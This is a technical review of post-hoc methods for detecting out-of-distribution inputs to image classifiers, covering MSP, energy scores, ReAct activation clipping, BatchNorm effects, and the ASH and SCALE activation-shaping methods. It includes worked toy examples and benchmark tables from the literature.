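# Activation rectification and virtual-logit methods for out-of-distribution detection

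## How a trained classifier is used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling inputs that resemble a model's training data from inputs that do not. The problem arises mostly with classifiers, because an ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option. It divides its probability among the classes it was trained on and outputs the most probable one, even when the image belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. *ViM* (Wang, Li et al., 2022) mentions that a model may confidently label a photograph of a crab as "clapping" when its training set contains nothing crab-like. A system that detects such inputs can pass them to a person instead of acting on the classifier's prediction.

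Post-hoc methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs with an already trained network, without changing its weights. Many of them work on the vector of numbers that enters the network's last layer. Activation shaping changes these numbers before the last layer computes the class scores, for instance by clipping large ones or setting small ones to zero. Virtual-logit methods measure how much of the vector lies in directions along which the vectors for training images vary little, and convert that amount into a score for an imaginary extra class.

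The detector consists of a scoring function S, which maps an input x to a single number, and a threshold τ. If S(x) ≥ τ, the system accepts x as in-distribution (ID), meaning that it plausibly comes from the training distribution, and keeps the classifier's prediction. Otherwise, it rejects x. τ is usually set so that the system accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires no out-of-distribution examples. Even if a method alters the activations to compute S, classification accuracy need not suffer, because the system can still read the class label from the unaltered activations, as Sun, Guo and Li (2021) point out in *ReAct*.

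### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs. The ID scores are 1.0, 2.0 and eighteen values above 3. The OOD scores are 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.7.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random in-distribution (ID) input gets a higher score than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). With 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs, there are 100 pairs to compare. Eighteen of the ID inputs score higher than all five OOD inputs, which accounts for 90 pairs. The ID input at 2.0 scores higher than three OOD inputs, and the one at 1.0 scores higher than two. The ID input therefore has the higher score in 95 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 95%. A detector that guessed at random would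 get 50%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass at a single threshold, the τ at which 95% of the ID inputs pass. Here, 19 of the 20 ID inputs pass at τ = 2.0. Two of the five OOD inputs also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. The same 25 scores give an AUROC that sounds excellent and an FPR95 that sounds poor because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores. A deployed system has to accept such low-scoring inputs to keep most of its legitimate traffic.

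FPR95 values from two papers are not comparable if the papers count different inputs as positives. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) counts ID inputs as positives, as the calculation above does, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but under the second, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the small example, the detector must catch all five OOD inputs to reach 95%, and it then also rejects the ID inputs at 1.0 and 2.0. FPR95 therefore drops from 40% to 10%, although the detector has not changed.

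### New classes and new appearances

An input can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where its class is new, or through covariate shift, where its class is familiar and only its appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes. In its examples, a semantic-shift detector should flag a bicycle if the system has no bicycle class, and a covariate-shift detector should flag night-time scenes, where the objects are familiar but accuracy is likely to fall.

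Post-hoc detection research mostly targets semantic shift, in which inputs come from new classes. Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier should give no answer for a new class, since every available answer is wrong, but should generalize to a familiar class in an unfamiliar style and classify it correctly. Sun and colleagues also limit their claims to semantic shift. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies a strict criterion to ImageNet, under which an image is OOD if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background.

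A low score may come from a strange object or from a blurry photograph of a dog, and the score alone does not show which. Zhang and colleagues argue that the blurry dog is still ID, since the classifier should call it a dog. They therefore also run a "full-spectrum" test, which adds covariate-shifted images to the ID side, and they found that every current approach had serious difficulty with it. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses the usual datasets for such tests: ImageNet-C (15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities), ImageNet-R (sketches, paintings and cartoons of ImageNet objects) and ImageNet-V2 (which tests for bias in how the original images were collected). In the standard test, the ID images all look like training images, so a good result does not show how much of the separation is due to content and how much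 to style.

### The usual test sets

Three in-distribution (ID) datasets are the most widely used. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane and bird. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. ImageNet (specifically ImageNet-1K) has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, which are larger than those in CIFAR.

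To build an OOD test set, researchers collect images whose classes do not occur in the ID set. This is difficult for ImageNet because its thousand classes cover much of what people photograph. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) assembled four sets that later papers adopted: subsets of iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and the whole of Textures. They selected by category name. Wang and colleagues objected that this let too many ID images through, and built OpenImage-O by checking images individually. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of the images in some older sets showed ImageNet objects, and extended the image-by-image approach in *NINCO*.

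| OOD set for ImageNet | Contents | Images | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 | far |
| SUN | 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | not included |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | not included |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface pattern | 5,640 | far |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs from Open Images | 17,632 | far |
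| ImageNet-O | images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence | 2,000 | not included |
| SSB-Hard | 980 classes semantically close to ImageNet's | 49,000 | near |
| NINCO | 64 classes, every image checked by hand | 5,879 | near |

Two of these test sets, ImageNet-O and SSB-Hard, are difficult by design. For ImageNet-O, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) removed the ImageNet-1K classes from the larger ImageNet-22K and kept images on which a ResNet-50 was confident, so a poor softmax result for a ResNet-50 on this set is expected. For SSB-Hard, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, picked classes by their semantic similarity to the training classes. They wanted to test for new content without the low-level differences in style that make a set like Textures easy to spot.

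OpenOOD is a shared benchmark that runs many detectors on the same data splits and the same trained networks, and sorts OOD sets into near and far. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD sets as those that differ from the ID set only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as those that also differ obviously in style. This works for CIFAR-10, where CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Textures and scenes from Places365 are far. Zhang and colleagues found the distinction too ambiguous for ImageNet's thousand classes, so they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. When a method does worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets than on its far-OOD sets, this is therefore partly because of how the sets were grouped.

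### From features to a score

Most of an image classifier's layers serve to turn the image into a list of numbers h, the feature vector or penultimate activations. In a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, h has 512 entries. One linear layer then computes a raw score, the logit, for each class k:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where w_k holds the weights of class k and b_k is its bias. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

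$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The range of values in h depends on the layers before it. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. GELU, proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), weights values by their magnitude and lets small negative ones through. BatchNorm shifts and rescales each activation with a mean and variance stored during training, while LayerNorm computes them from the input's own activations. A standard ResNet ends in a ReLU, so its features are non-negative, but this is no longer typical. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten highly accurate ImageNet models, of which only ResNet-152 and RegNet-Y-640 have non-negative features.

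The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability as a detection score, knowing that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. The exponentials magnify small differences between logits, so one class tends to receive nearly all the probability. Inflated probabilities can still be good enough for detection, which depends on ranking ID inputs above OOD inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90% because most digits scored even higher. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and scenes from SUN as the OOD set, average confidence on the scenes was 72% and the AUROC was 95%.

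Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is less reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs when the classifier has many classes. Huang and Li trained a ResNet on subsets of ImageNet and found that MSP's false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses the logits without normalizing them:

$$S_E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

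(They define energy with the opposite sign and a temperature parameter. At temperature 1, the formula above is their negative energy, and a higher value means a more familiar input.) The sum is never smaller than its largest term, so S_E is always at least as large as the highest logit, and it exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. The relation to MSP is exact:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k z_k - S_E(x)$$

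MSP therefore measures how far the winning class is ahead of the rest. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. Liu and colleagues illustrate the information MSP loses by comparing a CIFAR-10 image with an SVHN image. The images had MSP scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Energy also does better on average, though by a smaller margin. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, over six OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy, while AUROC only rose from 90.90% to 91.88%. On SVHN, the source of the illustrative image, energy had a better FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%). For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 66.95% with MSP and 58.41% with energy over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, and AUROCs of 81.99% and 86.17%. Energy is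 the better default on this evidence, but in the ImageNet tests it still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score, which is computed from the sum of the exponentials of the logits, follows the probability density of the inputs, and that the standard training loss raises the score on training data. However, the loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same constant to every logit of an input changes the energy score but not the softmax, so the loss does not determine the score's level for any input. Trained networks tend to give ID images high scores, but the loss does not guarantee this. *TriScore* (2026) describes a related problem in which some classes generally get larger logits than others, even when the evidence for the particular image is no stronger, and this offset affects the energy score. Its method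 subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the score.

### A two-class example

A small classifier with four activations, two classes and no bias illustrates the weakness of the energy score. The weights are (1, 0, 0.5, 0) for class A and (0, 1, 0.5, 0) for class B. The first activation is evidence for A, the second is evidence for B, the third counts equally for both, and the fourth affects neither logit.

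A familiar input with features (2.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) has logits of 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 for A and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for B. An unfamiliar input with features (0.3, 0.2, 4.4, 1.5) has logits of 0.3 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.5 for A and 0.2 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.4 for B.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (2.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 4.4, 1.5) |
| Logits (A, B) | (2.4, 0.6) | (2.5, 2.4) |
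| MSP | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Energy score | log(e^2.4 + e^0.6) = 2.55 | log(e^2.5 + e^2.4) = 3.14 |

The energy score wrongly ranks the unfamiliar input, at 3.14, above the familiar one, at 2.55, so any threshold that accepts the familiar input also accepts the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input carries almost no evidence for A or B in particular, but its third activation is so large that it raises both logits, and the energy score increases with both.

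MSP ranks this pair correctly because an increase shared by both classes cancels out in the softmax. The numbers are made up to illustrate a failure of the energy score and don't measure how often it occurs in real networks, where the energy score does better than MSP on average. A post-hoc method could address this failure by capping the third activation before it reaches the logits. It could also use the fourth activation, which is fifteen times as large for the unfamiliar input as for the familiar one. Because this activation has a weight of zero in both classes, it doesn't affect the logits, so neither MSP nor the energy score can use it. A detector has to take this information directly from the feature vector.

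## Clipping unusually large activations

In the two-class example, a single activation of 4.4 gave the unfamiliar input the higher energy score. ReAct (short for Rectified Activations) caps all activations at the same limit, which restricts how much any one of them can add to the logits. Sun and colleagues developed it after comparing how a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet responds to ImageNet photographs and to plant photographs from iNaturalist. For ImageNet, the average activation was almost the same in every unit, or position in the feature vector. For the plants, the averages varied widely between units, and some were very high.

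### The procedure

A user of ReAct carries out steps 1 and 2 once per network, and the remaining steps for every new input.

1. Run a sample of ID images through the trained network and pool all their penultimate activations.
2. Choose a percentile p and take the activation at that percentile as the cap c. With p = 90, 90% of the ID activations lie below c.
3. For a new input, replace each activation with the smaller of itself and c.
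4. Compute the logits from the clipped vector, using the network's original weights and biases.
5. Take the energy score of these logits and compare it with the threshold τ.

In symbols:

$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad \bar z_k = w_k \cdot \bar h + b_k, \qquad S_{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{\bar z_k}$$

The threshold τ has to be set using ID images' scores after clipping, because clipping changes those scores too. At p = 90, one in ten ID activations exceeds the cap, so ReAct clips about 205 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations for an average ImageNet photograph. The method therefore relies on clipping to reduce the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images.

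In the two-class example, a cap of c = 2 leaves the familiar input (2.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) and its score of 2.55 unchanged. The unfamiliar input changes from (0.3, 0.2, 4.4, 1.5) to (0.3, 0.2, 2.0, 1.5). Its logits fall from 2.5 and 2.4 to 0.3 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.3 and 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.2. Its energy score falls from 3.14 to log(e^1.3 + e^1.2) = 1.94, which is now below the familiar input's score. Any cap between 0.3 and about 3.2 gives the familiar input the higher score.

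A cap limits the size of each activation but not the number of large ones. If all four activations of an input are 2 or more, its clipped logits are 3.0 for both classes and its energy score is 3.69, well above that of the familiar input. ReAct would accept this input even though its features favour neither class.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on a pre-trained ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the ID set and p = 90, a value they chose using images of random noise.

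| OOD set | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% | 89.95% | 96.22% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% | 85.89% | 94.20% |
| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% | 82.86% | 91.58% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% | 85.99% | 89.80% |
| Average | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |

Clipping nearly halved the average share of OOD images that the detector accepted. FPR95 fell by 6 percentage points on Textures and by at least 31 points on each of the other three sets. The 25.05% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points between clipping and ODIN, the best earlier method in the comparison. ODIN, which perturbs the image slightly and divides the logits by a constant before applying the softmax, had an average FPR95 of 56.48%.

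These were the best results of any post-hoc method in the 2021 comparison, but later methods have done better. Guglielmo and Masana evaluated a ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's test sets for ImageNet, including the difficult near-OOD sets, and tuned any settings the methods had. The energy score reached an AUROC of 84.03% and ReAct 87.15%, while SCALE, which rescales the activations instead of clipping them, reached 90.42%.

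Clipping can precede any score that depends on the logits. Sun and colleagues also combined it with MSP and with ODIN, and repeated the tests with a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets. Each cell below gives the average FPR95 without and with clipping.

| ID set | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.95% → 58.28% | 56.48% → 44.10% | 58.41% → 31.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.72% → 75.45% | 66.21% → 59.91% | 71.93% → 59.61% |
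| CIFAR-10 | 56.71% → 53.81% | 31.10% → 28.81% | 35.60% → 32.91% |

On ImageNet, clipping improved the energy score by 27 points, ODIN by 12 and MSP by 9. The two-class example suggests one reason. Capping the third activation lowers both logits equally, so the energy score drops by 1.2 while MSP stays at 0.52. MSP can benefit only when clipping changes the gap between the largest logit and the others.

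The gains were much smaller with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, at two to three points for every score. The effect also varied with the kind of unfamiliar image, and clipping made some results worse even though the averages improved. On LSUN-Crop, which consists of patches cropped from scene photographs, clipping raised the FPR95 of the energy score from 10.19% to 16.99% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 34.78% to 39.99% for the CIFAR-100 network. On Textures, it lowered the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 from 85.87% to 59.15%.

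### How low to set the cap

Sun and colleagues varied the percentile on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The results are averages over the same four OOD sets, and the last column gives the clipped network's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Percentile p | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | ∞ | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
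| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations gives about half of the total improvement in FPR95, so the largest activations account for a disproportionate share of the errors that clipping removes. Results are similar for clipping thresholds from the 85th to the 95th percentile. Below the 85th, detection deteriorates quickly, and at the 65th it is considerably worse than with no clipping.

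A low cap fails because it also removes the evidence for the correct class. In the two-class example, the familiar input scores 0.61 higher than the unfamiliar one at c = 2, 0.33 higher at c = 1 and 0.11 higher at c = 0.5. At c = 0.3, the scores are equal because clipping makes the first three activations of the two inputs identical and the fourth doesn't affect the logits.

Clipping at the 90th percentile lowers classification accuracy by 1.33 points. It can change the predicted class because it lowers some logits more than others. The two-class network assigns an input whose first two activations are 3.0 and 2.5 to class A, but after clipping at 2 the classes tie. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) count this loss of accuracy as a disadvantage of ReAct. A system can avoid the loss by reading class labels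 from the unclipped activations, but it then has to compute the last layer twice.

### Why clipping might affect OOD images more

In their theoretical argument for ReAct, Sun and colleagues derive that clipping reduces OOD activations more than ID activations, and that this difference carries over to the logits.

They model an ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, which is a normally distributed value with mean μ and standard deviation σ_in whose negative values ReLU has replaced with zero. Clipping removes the part of an activation that exceeds c, and nothing from an activation below c. For a Gaussian of width s, the average amount removed is

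$$R(s) = s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right) - (c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right)\right]$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. ID activations lose R(σ_in) on average. The derivative of R with respect to s is φ((c − μ)/s), which is always positive, so clipping removes more from a wider distribution. The zeros that ReLU produces don't appear in the formula because they lie below any positive cap.

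For OOD images, Sun and colleagues let every unit have its own typical activation, as they had observed on iNaturalist. On all four OOD sets, the distribution of these unit averages was positively skewed, with a longer tail on the high side. Pooling the units gives a distribution that is wide and also skewed. They describe it before ReLU with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, which consists of two half-Gaussians joined at μ. The lower half has width (1 + ε)σ_out and the upper half (1 − ε)σ_out, so a negative ε stretches the upper tail. If the cap lies above μ, only the upper half matters, and the average amount removed simplifies to

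$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_{\text{out}}\big)$$

Skewness therefore has two effects. It makes the upper half wider, and it increases the share of activations that fall in that half. Sun and colleagues plot the result for μ = 0.5 and c = 1. With these values and some illustrative widths, the formulas give the following amounts:

| Activations | Width σ | Skewness ε | Average amount removed |
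|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| OOD, skewed only | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.14 |
| OOD, wider only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| OOD, wider and skewed | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.48 |

The second part of the argument concerns the logits. Let δ be the difference between the average amounts that clipping removes from an OOD activation and from an ID activation, and assume that δ is the same for every unit. The average logit of class k then falls further for OOD images than for ID images by

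$$\delta \sum_i w_{k,i}$$

This is positive only if the weights of class k have a positive sum. If the sum is negative, removing the same extra amount from every unit raises the logit. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. They note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that their experiments don't impose it.

### Gaps in the argument

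Sun and colleagues say that assuming positive sums loses no generality, because adding a positive constant t to every weight leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Adding t also raises every logit, however, and therefore raises the energy score, by t times the sum of the activations.

In the two-class example, the weights of each class already sum to 1.5. Adding 1 to every weight doesn't change the class probabilities, but it raises each input's clipped energy score by the sum of its clipped activations, which is 3.1 for the familiar input and 4.0 for the unfamiliar one. The scores become 5.65 and 5.94, so clipping at c = 2 no longer corrects the ranking. ReAct can therefore have different effects on two networks with identical class probabilities. This failure isn't inevitable, since Sun and colleagues report that clipping did help in an experiment where they added such a constant. But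 the theoretical step doesn't cover the energy score of an arbitrary network. Xu and colleagues rely on the same step in their analysis of pruning.

The models of the activations are also questionable. Xu and colleagues model both ID and OOD activations as rectified Gaussians, with no extra skewness for OOD. They used a chi-square test to check whether each image's activations before ReLU are compatible with a Gaussian. The average p-value was 0.296 for ImageNet, between 0.155 and 0.262 for SSB-Hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O, 0.099 for Textures and 0.083 for iNaturalist. They consider a Gaussian reasonable for every dataset because all the averages exceed 0.05. But failing to reject a Gaussian doesn't establish that the data are Gaussian, and the low values for iNaturalist and Textures don't rule out the skewness that Sun and colleagues observed.

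The derivation also uses the same μ for ID and OOD activations. If ID activations are typically higher, clipping can remove more from them than from OOD activations. With a cap of 1 and a width of 0.5, raising μ from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the average amount clipped from an ID activation from 0.04 to 0.20, which is more than clipping removes from the skewed OOD activations of the same width in the table above.

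On CIFAR-10, clipping seems to remove more from ID images than from OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana sorted the activations of each image by size and averaged them at each rank. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the largest activations were higher for OOD images than for ID images, on every OOD set. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they were lower for OOD images. In their tests, ReAct slightly reduced the average AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 90.00% to 89.31%. Sun and colleagues had found a small improvement, from 93.57% to 94.27%, with a differently trained network and other OOD sets. Neither study found the strong benefit on CIFAR-10 that ReAct has on ImageNet.

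Even where OOD images have larger activations, comparing average scores may not explain why clipping improves detection. AUROC depends on how much the ID and OOD scores overlap, and the overlap can shrink because the averages move apart or because each set of scores becomes less spread out. Guglielmo and Masana tested another method, which lowers an activation only if it exceeds the average ID activation of the same rank. On ImageNet, this reduced the average energy score from 17.16 to 16.16 for ID images and from 12.31 to 11.85 for OOD images. The gap between the averages narrowed from 4.85 to 4.31, yet AUROC rose by 2.01 points because the standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 4.38 to 3.29 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.96 for OOD images.

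ReAct applies one cap to all activations, so this experiment doesn't directly explain its results. The experiment does show that reducing activations can improve detection even when ID scores fall further than OOD scores. A full explanation of ReAct would have to account for the spread of the scores, which Sun and colleagues' derivation leaves out.

### Does BatchNorm cause the large activations?

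The derivation takes the skewness of OOD activations as given. To explain where it comes from, Sun and colleagues point to the statistics that BatchNorm (batch normalization) stores during training. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, BatchNorm computes

$$\text{BatchNorm}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z-m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta$$

where m and v are the stored mean and variance of the unit, and γ and β are parameters that the network learned. Suppose a unit has a stored mean of 1 and a stored variance of 0.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns an average ID value of 1 into 0. If the unit averages 3 on a set of OOD images, the same calculation gives (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4. Because every unit has its own mismatch, some end up with very high activations and others don't, which fits the uneven pattern on iNaturalist.

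Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored statistics with ones computed from a batch of OOD images. The average activations on iNaturalist became almost the same in every unit, as they are for ImageNet. Without any clipping, the energy score now reached an AUROC of 99.59% on iNaturalist, 99.09% on SUN, 98.32% on Places and 91.43% on Textures, better than ReAct on all four sets. (The original table has the headings for SUN and Places the wrong way round, to judge by the ReAct results in it, and the error recurs in Sun's dissertation, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023).)

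Correcting the statistics removed the large activations in this ResNet-50, which is good evidence that mismatched statistics contribute to them. The experiment is weaker evidence about detection, because applying the corrected statistics requires knowing in advance which images are OOD, which is what a detector is supposed to determine. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is unrealistic and call it an oracle. They also describe its results as an upper bound on what ReAct can achieve, but they don't prove this, and changing the normalization is a different operation from capping the final activations.

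A batch of images from one source also contains information that a single image lacks. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already used this with generative models, which estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution. These models can assign higher likelihoods to individual OOD images than to ID images, as Glow does with SVHN house numbers when trained on CIFAR-10. When BatchNorm made each image's likelihood depend on the rest of its batch, batches of OOD images received much lower likelihoods than batches of ID images. However, a deployed classifier rarely receives OOD inputs in separate batches, and the statistics of a mixed batch would lie between those of the two groups.

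The stored statistics can also be used for single images, as in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), which uses them to set clipping limits. After BatchNorm, each unit's training values have a known mean and standard deviation, and the method clips the unit to within λ standard deviations of that mean. Unlike ReAct, which uses ID images to estimate a single upper cap for all units, this method gives each unit its own range, limits unusually low values as well, and takes the limits from the trained network.

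If mismatched BatchNorm statistics were the only cause of the large activations, clipping should not help networks without BatchNorm. Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet networks that used group normalization (GroupNorm) or weight normalization (WeightNorm) instead. GroupNorm computes the mean and variance from the current input, within groups of channels, and WeightNorm rescales the weights rather than the activations. Neither stores activation statistics from training, so this mismatch cannot arise.

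| Normalization | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |
| WeightNorm | 50.34% | 26.80% | 87.62% | 93.76% |
| GroupNorm | 66.28% | 51.58% | 85.38% | 87.48% |

The WeightNorm network benefited almost as much as the BatchNorm network, and its activations on iNaturalist were similarly uneven. Its largest gain was on Textures, where its FPR95 fell from 61.65% to 13.74%, while the BatchNorm network's fell only from 53.72% to 47.30%. The GroupNorm network gained less on average. On Textures, its FPR95 improved from 69.17% to 62.50%, but its AUROC worsened from 83.22% to 81.76%.

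BatchNorm can therefore be only part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues suggest that all these networks adapt to their training data and so respond abnormally to anything else, but this doesn't explain why the abnormal activations should be large instead of small. They also cite a proof by Matthias Hein and co-authors that a ReLU network can produce arbitrarily large activations for inputs far from the training data. The proof doesn't predict how a particular network will respond to an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar plant, and on CIFAR-10 the familiar images produce the largest activations.

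## Pruning small activations and rescaling the rest

ReAct clips an input's largest activations, whereas ASH (activation shaping) keeps them and sets the rest to zero. At the 90th percentile, this leaves about 205 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues found that their most effective variants, which also enlarge or replace the remaining activations, improve detection more than clipping does. They had no theory of why the method works and invited others to explain it. Xu and colleagues responded to that invitation and concluded that the pruning was a mistake, and their method, SCALE, rescales activations without pruning any.

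### Four ways to change the activations

ASH has three variants, which differ from SCALE and from each other only in step 4 of the following procedure.

1. Choose a percentile p, once per network.
2. For a new input, find t, the activation at that percentile of the input's own feature vector.
3. Add up all activations to get Q, and those above t to get Q_p. Compute the ratio r.
4. Change the activations as the table below shows.
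5. Compute the logits with the network's original weights and biases, take their energy score and compare it with the threshold τ.

$$Q=\sum_i h_i,\qquad Q_p=\sum_{i:\,h_i>t} h_i,\qquad r=\frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

| Method | Activations above t | All other activations |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-P (prune) | unchanged | 0 |
| ASH-B (prune and binarize) | Q/n each, where n is their number | 0 |
| ASH-S (prune and scale) | multiplied by exp(r) | 0 |
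| SCALE | multiplied by exp(r) | multiplied by exp(r) |

ReAct computes its cap from a sample of ID images, whereas ASH computes its pruning threshold t from each input. Djurisic and colleagues also tried a single t computed from the training data, but ASH-S performed worse with it at every pruning level.

With non-negative features, Q_p cannot exceed Q, so r is at least 1 and the multiplier exp(r) is at least e (about 2.72). r is high when many units share the total activation and close to 1 when a few units account for nearly all of it. SCALE and ASH-S therefore scale up inputs less when a few units dominate. ReAct also lowers the scores of such inputs, so the two approaches conflict less than they appear to.

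SCALE multiplies every activation by the same positive number. If the biases are zero, this multiplies every logit by that number too, so the highest logit stays the highest. With nonzero biases, the highest logit can change, because biases are added after the scaling. Suppose the features add 0.2 more to class A's logit than to class B's, but B's bias is 0.3 higher. The original network predicts B by a margin of 0.1. Multiplying the activations by 3 increases the features' contribution to A's lead to 0.6, and the prediction changes to A. Xu and colleagues say SCALE is guaranteed to preserve accuracy. This is strictly true only without biases, but accuracy in their ImageNet test was 76.18% with and without scaling. Pruning reduced accuracy in tests by Djurisic and colleagues, from 76.13% to 74.98% when ASH-S discarded 90% of the activations, and to 64.98% when it discarded 99%.

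The multiplier also makes the energy score easier to interpret. It widens the gaps between logits, which reduces the weight of every class but the top one. For a ResNet-50, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) calculated in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the largest logit made up 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images before scaling, and at least 99.9% for both afterwards. The SCALE score is thus almost exactly exp(r) times the largest logit, so an input can score high because its largest logit is high or because its activation is widely spread.

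### The two-class example with two activations kept

In the two-class example, the activations of the familiar input (2.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) sum to 3.1, and the two largest sum to 2.8, so r = 3.1/2.8 = 1.107 and the multiplier is 3.03. The unfamiliar input (0.3, 0.2, 4.4, 1.5) has r = 6.4/5.9 = 1.085 and a multiplier of 2.96.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no change | 2.55 | 3.14 | wrong |
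| ASH-P | 2.53 | 2.89 | wrong |
| ASH-B | 2.52 | 2.29 | right |
| ASH-S | 7.26 | 7.20 | right, barely |
| SCALE | 7.27 | 7.95 | wrong |

SCALE gives the familiar input a larger multiplier, as intended, but only 2% larger. The unfamiliar input's largest logit is 4% higher (2.5 against 2.4), and its second logit adds to its score.

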